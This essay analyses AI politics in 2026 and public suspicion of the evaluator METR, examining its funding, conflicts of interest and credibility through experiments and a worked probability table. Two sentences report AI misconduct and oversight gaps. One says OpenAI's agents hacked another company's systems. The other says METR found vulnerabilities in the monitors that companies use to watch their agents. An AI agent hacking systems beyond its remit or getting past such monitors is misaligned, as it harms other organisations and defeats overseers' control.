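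Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It had not become law a year later. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

**Data center bans.** A ban can be enforced without anyone evaluating a model, but it treats a data center that trains a dangerous model the same as one that stores family photos. A local ban can push a project into the next county, but enough local bans would probably make computing power scarcer and more expensive. That might slow AI development and give evaluators more time, but it wouldn't give them access to models or power over their release.

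Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes corporate influence on government, argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that people who really fear extinction should be willing to accept blunt policies. He compares such policies to chemotherapy, which also harms healthy cells, and to knocking down part of a building to contain a fire. The argument has some force against safety advocates who reject every measure that isn't ideal. But a blunt policy still has to reduce the risk. A national limit on the computing power used to train AI might do that, but a county zoning rule probably wouldn't.

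Liability law makes a company pay when its product causes harm, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Courts already enforce it, so it requires no new agency. The journalist David Sirota (2026) argues that "tech oligarchs" want people to think governments can't control AI without deferring to the industry's supposed brilliance, and that liability law shows they can. He considers corruption the real existential risk, because politicians who depend on the industry can veto rules that the public wants. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, similarly ask why anyone should panic when existing laws would be enough.

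Each side in a liability case hires its own experts, who usually appear after the harm is done. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with an existential risk. An invented example shows why. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is at most $1 billion. It therefore has only about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

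Some on the left don't consider disaster a serious possibility. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes a split between Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of grave dangers to humanity, and people who dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", an exaggeration of AI's power that helps the companies selling it. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies are burning through investors' money. Anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch has little reason to fund a laboratory to measure the danger, but could still want courts to punish a company whose chatbot harms a child.

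**Industry money.** Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money so unpopular that candidates refuse it. This would not directly help expert oversight, but it might protect a future regulator from capture by reducing the influence that companies can buy. The effort has had some success. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

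The companies are adapting as well. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation, says that public fear has made it untenable for executives to oppose every rule. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she concludes that they are trying to get into "the driver's seat" instead. If that is right, the next fights will be over the content of laws, and campaigners will need people who can tell a strong evaluation requirement from a weak one.

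Guardrails Alliance's funders include the American Association of University Professors, the American Federation of Teachers, the left-wing Working Families Party, and current and former tech workers, Wimbish reported when the group launched its first ads, which attacked "AI oligarchs". Since professors help fund this populist campaign, it would be a mistake to assume that the group is hostile to expertise.

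### Whether AI safety belongs in the fight against corporate power

Many of these campaigners want AI safety advocates to join them. One is a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York. Writing in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, the adviser argues roughly as follows:

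- Any rule that greatly reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also greatly reduce AI companies' profits.
- The companies will therefore fight it, including Anthropic, whose reputation as the responsible company may be a branding exercise.
- The populist left and the labor movement have long experience of beating corporations, and their message is popular.
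- Laws against other harms, such as replacing workers without compensation or putting chatbots in schools, also cut into the companies' profits and make society more resilient to a catastrophe.

The adviser's argument is weakest in its last step. Even if every effective safety rule costs the companies money, a rule can cost them money without making AI safer. A law that compensates laid-off workers, for example, might be an excellent idea without changing the chance of losing control of an AI system. The adviser can reply that weaker companies would be easier to regulate later, which is plausible but only helps if someone does regulate them.

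Leicht made the opposite case in September 2025. He argued that people join a movement because of its specific demands and see leaders who change those demands as traitors, but that AI safety has to keep changing its demands because the technology keeps changing. A movement built a few years earlier around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable goal.

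Leicht noted that road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no comparable way to see the risk of extinction fall, so he expected anger at corporations, environmental worries and other popular causes to take over a movement focused on that risk. He also feared that opponents would dismiss genuine public concern as the work of wealthy donors, and that the movement's excesses would damage the reputation of experts linked to it. He preferred narrow groups with a definite constituency, such as Encode.

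Supporters of a broad coalition think this ignores how laws get made. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organized constituencies will shape what it does. If AI safety advocates stay out, the law will leave out their concerns. McCoy traces the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centers to the same cause that worries safety advocates, which is that a small group of investors and executives has too much power and no guardrails. The article also reports that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, and that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, surely too few to worry a senator, as McCoy argues.

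### How the two arguments fit the events of 2026

Leicht was right that other grievances would dominate. Candidates and voters talked about electricity bills, corruption and living costs, and none of the 41 local measures concerned model testing. But most opponents of data centers were never part of a safety movement, so their priorities don't really show such a movement drifting away from safety. Organizations that began with AI safety are a better test of that.

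In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, with better enforcement. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had wanted for years.

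Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings and did not mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht blames the alliance that defeated the moratorium. It had united child safety groups, unions and populists of the left and right to protect state laws, and most of them would never trade those laws for narrow rules on AI safety.

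This comes close to what Leicht had predicted. A coalition formed around one demand could not easily accept a trade that would have funded more government evaluators. But Leicht liked the draft, so he is not a neutral judge of its opponents. He concedes that it was very unlikely to pass and that waiting for a better offer was not unreasonable. And professional advocates, rather than an uncontrollable crowd, decided to fight it. They may have judged that two working state laws were worth more than a federal promise.

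His fear that organizing would discredit public concern looks much less justified. Politicians took the anger more seriously after a year of organizing and tens of millions of dollars in spending. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Perhaps the local opposition was too obviously real for anyone to blame it on donors. The same accusation might do more damage to public concern about extinction.

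The Guardrails adviser's case also has mixed support. The anti-corporate message was popular, and the pressure on industry donors worked at least once. But some of Anthropic's $40 million presumably helped elect supporters of AI regulation, which counts against the adviser's view that AI companies can't be allies. The adviser would answer that Anthropic supports only weak rules, and cites a "milquetoast" bill that the company circulated. This disagreement won't be settled until Congress considers a law that would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

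So far, the alliance has been much better at blocking things than at building them, partly because blocking takes less agreement. People with different reasons can all vote against a data center, but to pass an evaluation law, they must agree on who does the testing, what gets tested and who pays. The winners had not settled these questions by the election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted a week later that there was no robust set of policies to address workers' fears. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported a new effort to work out how to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

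The way the populist groups won could also make an evaluation law harder to pass. Nearly all of their targets were Republicans. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on ads against two of them, Husted and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Gage says the populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029. The voters who rejected data centers came from both parties, and Hawley's name is on the bill that would do most for technical evaluation. Turning AI oversight into a Democratic cause could lose the support of both Hawley and the Republicans among those voters.

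## How suspicion of AI companies spreads to their evaluators

From September to December 2026, critics on the left and the right accused METR of belonging to the industry it evaluates. METR does have close social and professional ties to AI companies, and it disclosed several of them itself. But public documents don't support the most damaging accusation, that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

### From the company to the evaluator

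The suspicion usually develops like this:

1. The company puts profit ahead of the public.
2. The evaluator depends on the company, or shares its friends, funders or former staff.
3. People tend to favor those they depend on or feel close to.
4. The evaluator's findings therefore serve the company.
5. The public should ignore them.

Whether an evaluator has ties to an AI company is a question of fact. People tend to favor their friends, which is a reason to put less trust in a reassuring finding from an evaluator with such ties, but not to ignore an unwelcome one. If Anthropic's friends report that Anthropic has a problem, the friendship makes the report more believable.

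Anger at an AI company makes its ties to evaluators look sinister. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the links among AI companies, charities and evaluators. He then asks readers to imagine the same links in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, charities with names like "Carboniferous Giving", and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". The arrangement sounds worse because many readers already distrust oil companies. Someone who distrusts AI companies as much will see METR's ties to them the same way, even if METR has not changed.

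### Experiments on funding, disclosure and blame

None of the experiments below tested AI evaluators. The closest evidence comes from medicine and food research, where scientists have studied for years how people react to industry money.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. The odds that a physician would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The physicians preferred drugs from rigorous trials, but company funding lowered their opinion of rigorous trials about as much as of weak ones.

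A careful AI evaluation could therefore lose as much credibility from a tie to a company as a careless one. METR's ties are weaker than those in the experiment, because it doesn't take payment from the companies. But voters may rely even more than physicians on who paid, because most of them can't judge an AI evaluation the way physicians can judge a trial.

Members of the public react similarly. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate imaginary research partnerships. People rated a partnership lower if it included a food company, even when it also included a university or a government agency. The team's 2019 paper, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research*, tested safeguards against industry influence and found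 that they may have little effect on how fair people think the research process is. Safeguards may still make research more trustworthy, but the public may not give researchers much credit for them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. METR has much more to lose from exaggerating than a stranger in a laboratory game, since it hopes to publish for years, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

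There is less evidence on whether blaming one elite lowers trust in another. The most relevant is Merkley's experiment, in which populist rhetoric that didn't mention experts strengthened people's existing distrust of them. A German study by Schwarz and Bless (1992), *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians*, suggests that the effect depends on how people group elites. Students who had just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less but other individual politicians more, apparently because those individuals looked good by comparison.

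If evaluators are like the politicians in the study, a speech about one company's misconduct might improve METR's reputation, while a speech about "tech elites" might damage it. This is speculative, because the study was small and didn't look at evaluators. But campaigners who want evaluators to keep the public's trust lose little by naming the company they are criticizing.

### How much a suspicion should count

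A hypothetical example shows how much suspicion should reduce someone's confidence in a finding. Suppose an honest evaluator tests 100 safe AI models and 100 unsafe ones. It passes 90 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes has an 82% chance of being safe (90 out of 110). It fails the other 10 safe models and 80 unsafe ones, so a model that fails has an 11% chance of being safe (10 out of 90).

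Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator passes everything to please the company. On average, the voter should expect 95 of the safe models to pass, halfway between 90 and 100, and 60 of the unsafe ones, halfway between 20 and 100. A pass now means a 61% chance that the model is safe. A fail still means an 11% chance, because an evaluator that passes everything never fails a model.

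Other voters suspect the opposite, that the evaluator fails every model because it profits from alarm. A voter who puts the chance of that at 50% should still see a 38% chance that a model is safe after a fail, and an 82% chance after a pass, the same as without the suspicion. The table adds two more cases.

| What the voter believes about the evaluator | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a fail |
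|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 82% | 11% |
| 50% chance that it passes everything | 61% | 11% |
| 50% chance that it fails everything | 82% | 38% |
| Equal chances that it is honest, passes everything or fails everything | 61% | 38% |
| Its findings have nothing to do with the models | 50% | 50% |

A voter who distrusts AI companies should still take an evaluator's warnings seriously, unless they also suspect the evaluator of exaggerating or think its findings are worthless.

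Each pass strengthens the suspicion that an evaluator passes everything. A voter who starts out thinking this is 50% likely should raise that to 65% after one pass, because such an evaluator is more likely than an honest one to pass a model. After three passes the figure reaches 86%, and if a fourth model passes, the voter should see only a 53% chance that it is safe. If the voter knew that the first three models were safe, the suspicion would rise only to 58%, since an honest evaluator passes most safe models too. To limit this suspicion, an evaluator that keeps passing models needs people to find out whether its earlier judgments were right.

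In this example, by contrast, a single fail proves that the evaluator doesn't pass everything. Real evaluators are harder to clear of suspicion, because one that wanted to please a company could publish minor criticisms to look independent. METR has published some criticisms that seem more than minor. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes tests in which its staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

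In its November review of Anthropic, METR agreed that risk was low but expressed doubt about the early warning threshold. A voter who suspects METR of pleasing Anthropic should discount the reassurance and take the doubt seriously, while a voter who suspects it of selling fear should do the reverse, so reading the same review could leave the two further apart.

### Anthropic's proposal and the case against METR

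On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. It proposed that every leading AI company host embedded evaluators, "such as METR", to check that it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks and said Anthropic would go ahead without waiting for its rivals. METR staff were already working at Anthropic, where they had started on 12 August according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

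The newsletter writer SE Gyges made the fullest case against the proposal four days later. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No" and gives several reasons:

- **Authority.** A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.
- **Staff.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
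- **Social ties.** METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges also thinks that METR's funding traces back to investors in Anthropic.

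Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Some of the language is excessive, such as calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors "a malicious lie" without showing that Amodei knew it was false. But the comparison is poor, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law.

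METR's own account of an earlier project supports the point about authority. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not block the final report, but any of them could have left the project beforehand without the public finding out. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

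This is the best evidence that dependence on companies affects what an evaluator publishes. It doesn't show that METR changed a conclusion, and METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a claim that isn't solidly defensible is also good practice. But readers can't tell how often METR would have made the same choice about a company it didn't depend on.

The work at Anthropic raised similar doubts. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. That is a serious study, but it is far from continuous supervision of a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's explanation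 is plausible, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research would help competitors, but a suspicious reader has no way to check it.

Many people will never hear about these limits. AP (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group". Someone who reads that and later learns about the redactions may feel misled, even though METR disclosed them at the top of its report.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, points out that one of the evaluators on the November assessment was talking to Anthropic about a job. In the report's checklist, METR answered "No" to the question of whether any evaluator was working for the company at the same time. The answer was accurate, but a possible future salary can influence someone as easily as a current one. METR had disclosed the job talks itself.

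Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his recent employment at OpenAI. This example is weaker because a former employee can be either hostile or loyal to an old employer, but readers can't consider either possibility if they don't know he worked there.

Accenture, like METR, has conflicts of interest as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two business relationships with the company it evaluates. METR is clearly more financially independent than Accenture.

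Bak-Coleman found that Goodfire, a startup that OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November, had received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, people could suspect Goodfire of being too harsh on OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that Goodfire's assessment will be unfair.

### What the documents show about METR's money

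The commentator Kevin Bass made the most serious accusation about money in a post on 14 September. Bass (2026) claimed to have audited Anthropic's finances and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic stock now worth more than $7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass said the foundation is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, including METR, all of which depend financially on Anthropic's success.

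The table compares the main claims about METR's funding with public documents. Good Ventures gives much of its money through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

| Claim | Source | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | Bass | Unsupported. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens |
| METR depends on Good Ventures and its Anthropic stock | Bass | Unsupported. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete |
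| METR received $10 million of Coefficient Giving's money through the RAND Corporation | Gyges | Unconfirmed. METR's list doesn't name RAND as a donor |
| METR grew out of a group that Open Philanthropy funded | Gyges | Confirmed |
| People who invested in Anthropic also fund evaluators | Bak-Coleman | Confirmed for METR, though the known amount is small |

METR says that most of its income comes from donations and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The free tokens it gets from Anthropic are a real benefit, and METR calls the amount "significant". Without them, METR would have to pay for some of its research or do less of it. But companies give evaluators free use of a model partly because evaluators can't test it otherwise, so "payroll" is a misleading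 word for this arrangement.

METR used to be less strict about donations. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes named this policy, which METR's present ban has ended, and free model access as examples of conflicting incentives.

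Even if Bass is right about how much Anthropic stock Good Ventures holds, that wouldn't show that METR depends on the foundation. METR's named donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out money from Good Ventures. METR could settle much of this by publishing every large donation with its amount.

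The claim about RAND has the same problem. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Even without such an understanding, a $10 million grant whose money originally came from an investor in Anthropic would be worth disclosing.

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organization in late 2023. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Some of METR's staff, including Cotra, also came from Open Philanthropy. These links are stronger evidence of how small the field was than of who controls METR now.

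Two of Anthropic's early investors have ties to METR's funding. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round listed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which donates to METR. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR also acknowledges donations recommended by the fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn in 2025, most of it matching money.

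Tallinn's gift is under 1% of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in commitments over six months in 2026, so METR could afford to lose it. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to pause the development of advanced AI, so his investment in Anthropic is a poor guide to what he would like METR to find. The amount Schmidt Sciences has given is unknown, and its funding would matter more if it were a large share of METR's total.

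Evaluators' conflict of interest may well get worse. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a hack of another company's systems by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such grants depends on AI companies going public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

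METR's ban probably rules out gifts that Anthropic's founders direct themselves while they work there. It is less clear whether the ban covers money they have given to a foundation that somebody else runs. As more of the charitable money for AI safety comes from shares in AI companies, an evaluator that refuses all such money will have fewer sources of funding.

### The charge that warnings about AI serve the companies

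Many critics distrust the evaluators' warnings more than their reassurances, because they think fear of AI helps AI companies. People who want much more regulation make versions of this charge, as do people who want almost none.

In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) calls AI executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and delays government oversight. He cites Brian Merchant's idea of "doom marketing", a version of the "criti-hype" complaint in which the companies themselves exaggerate to attract investors and customers. Barrett argues that if Amodei really believes AI companies must slow down, Anthropic could simply do so. His criticism is of the executives; he supports regulation and wants Congress to act on existing safety proposals.

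In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, Cooper (2026) describes the executives' call for a coordinated slowdown as a request for help in setting up an illegal cartel. He also thinks that AI safety advocates have "effectively seized control" of the policy debate with very little evidence. The cartel concern is a real one, because competition law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In his essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying such an agreement, so a reader persuaded by Cooper could see METR as an inspector for the cartel.

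Evaluators can address Cooper's complaint about evidence. He was skeptical of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was very uncertain about both numbers, but they describe a real company, not an imaginary scenario. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might persuade a skeptic.

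On the right, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens evaluators to the "censorship industry", its name for the researchers who tracked disinformation on social media. It describes a loop in which alarming findings lead to press coverage, which gives evaluators more power. It objects to the politics of METR's chief executive, and to METR's work with RAND because RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. It also complains that investors in AI companies fund the people who assess them, which is almost exactly Bak-Coleman's point. The two have little else in common, as Bak-Coleman wants evaluators to be more independent, while the foundation worries about giving them any power.

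AI companies do have motives to exaggerate the dangers of their products. A frightening product may sound valuable, and strict rules can be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. But AI companies disagree about whether the warnings are good for business. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that accounts linked to Andreessen Horowitz and to Leading the Future, the industry's largest political group, helped promote the attacks on AI safety groups. If fear of AI helped the whole industry, Leading the Future would have no reason to fight it. At most, fear could help Anthropic and OpenAI at the expense of other companies.

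A company's motives also can't show whether its warnings are true. A burglar alarm company profits from fear of burglary, but crime statistics are a better guide to the risk than the company's accounts. For AI, the comparable evidence would have to come from evaluators, which is why suspicion of them does so much damage. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A safety advocate could read that estimate as a warning and an investor as good news. Anyone who already thinks warnings are advertising will find it easy to believe that METR was helping with the sale.

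### Who spread the attacks on METR

Johnston's study investigated whether the backlash was spontaneous. The backlash began just after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that received 173 million views. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was criticism of METR. Others described effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, as a "doomer cult", or tied AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after the resignation.

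Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston concludes that industry insiders largely drove the campaign, and that the accusation of running a paid influence operation applies to the accusers as well as their targets.

Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He also searched for accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his results can't show what share of all criticism of METR came from people with ties to the industry. The sudden rise could reflect coordination, but Amodei's essay had also just put METR in the news, and many people may have looked into it for the first time.

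The source of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. An industry group can promote an accurate statement about METR's social ties because the statement is useful to the group. But the study shows that people don't always conclude on their own that an evaluator belongs to the corrupt elite. Groups with money and large audiences encourage that belief, and some of those groups represent companies that would rather not have evaluators. Anti-corporate voters can end up repeating an argument that one part of the industry is promoting against another.

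### Criticisms that METR could answer and those it couldn't

METR could make changes that would give critics reason to withdraw several of their criticisms. It could take anyone who is discussing a job with a company off the assessment of that company, publish its large donations, and pay for its tokens, at least for work that doesn't require special access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that repeatable tests matter alongside access. If others could repeat the tests, the public would rely less on METR's word.

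METR can't fix its lack of authority alone, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator that works by invitation. A law or a binding contract could change that, and Gyges asks for both, but Congress would have to pass the law and the companies would have to agree to the contract.

Bak-Coleman's criticism is harder to classify. He writes that the problem is the field's structure and how it looks from outside, whatever the intentions of the people in it. He holds METR to a test from its own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding, and METR deserves credit for adopting it. But the result depends partly on what the outsider already thinks of AI companies. If every past job, friendship and indirect donation counted, very few people who know how to evaluate an advanced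 model would pass, because many of them learned to do it in or near the companies.

Some criticisms of METR apply whatever it finds. Bass argues that METR can't be trusted to find Anthropic's models safe, because its funders own Anthropic stock, or to find them dangerous, because the same network is "selling the problem" in order to sell the solution. For someone who accepts both arguments, a pass and a fail mean the same thing, as in the last row of the earlier table. New donors might answer the complaint about stock, but METR could hardly publish a finding that disproves Bass's other objection, that everyone in the field belongs to one community with one ideology.

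Foundation for Freedom Online's deeper objection is to unelected experts deciding which AI systems people may use. That is a legitimate position about who should hold power, and no conflict-of-interest policy can address it either, because it applies even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Elected politicians would have to answer it by deciding how much authority evaluators get and who can overrule them.

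METR itself disclosed much of the evidence used against it, including its social ties, the companies' right to leave a project silently, the redactions and the job talks. A less open evaluator with the same conflicts would have given its critics far less to quote. If critics treat each disclosure only as proof of guilt, evaluators will have a strong incentive to disclose less, and the public will find it harder to tell which of them deserve its trust.

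## What happens to experts' credibility when they join a campaign

An AI expert accused of belonging to the industry could respond by campaigning against it. Anti-corporate groups would probably welcome the help, but people who oppose the campaign may stop trusting the expert. Experiments suggest that the loss of trust depends on what the expert does. Endorsing a candidate badly damages trust among the other candidate's supporters. Recommending a policy usually does little harm, and the effect of protesting depends on how disruptive the protest is.

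### When a science journal endorsed Joe Biden

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The following summer, Zhang tested how learning about the endorsement affected 4,260 American adults (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

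Trump supporters who read about Nature's endorsement of Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. Biden supporters rated it only 0.11 and 0.05 higher, and the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In an electorate split evenly between the two groups, the journal's rating for being well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations on average. The endorsement had no clear effect on what people thought of either candidate.

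Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement, 23% asked for Nature's article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so participants had a practical reason to want good information.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although most scientists had no part in the endorsement. Zhang cautions that this may happen only with famous journals that people see as representing science. Few voters would see METR as representing science, but they could easily come to see it as representing AI evaluation, because it is the best-known name in that small field.

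The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure Nature had made one. People expect advocacy groups to take sides, so one that endorses a candidate probably loses less trust than a testing organization would.

Participants answered only once, right after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the distrust lasts. It also didn't test how trust would have changed if Nature had made the same criticisms of Trump without endorsing Biden. That would be closer to the situation of an evaluator who criticizes an AI company but stays out of elections.

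### Advice, rallies and civil disobedience

Scientists who recommend policies usually keep their credibility. In an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), a climate scientist who advocated various policies in a news interview lost credibility only when calling for more nuclear power plants. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, cites the experiment as evidence that climate scientists can safely support widely accepted measures such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

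In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues had people read a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr. Wilson. He described a danger, and in some versions he also made a mild or controversial proposal. Mild proposals never hurt his credibility, and they raised it on climate change and severe weather. Of the four controversial proposals, only a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot made him less credible.

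Activism lowers a scientist's credibility more. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans compared an activist scientist with one who wasn't an activist. In the first, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. In the second, with 636, the activist organized protests outside company offices and had been arrested for trying to block trains. The table shows some of the results in standard deviations, which puts them on roughly the same scale. The figures for Beall and colleagues are for overall credibility, and the others are for knowledge or competence.

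| What the expert did | Source | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed Biden, as judged by Trump supporters | Zhang | −0.85 |
| Organized protests at company offices and tried to block trains | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.63 |
| Proposed compulsory yearly flu shots | Beall and colleagues | −0.27 |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.15 |
| Endorsed Biden, as judged by Biden supporters | Zhang | +0.11 |
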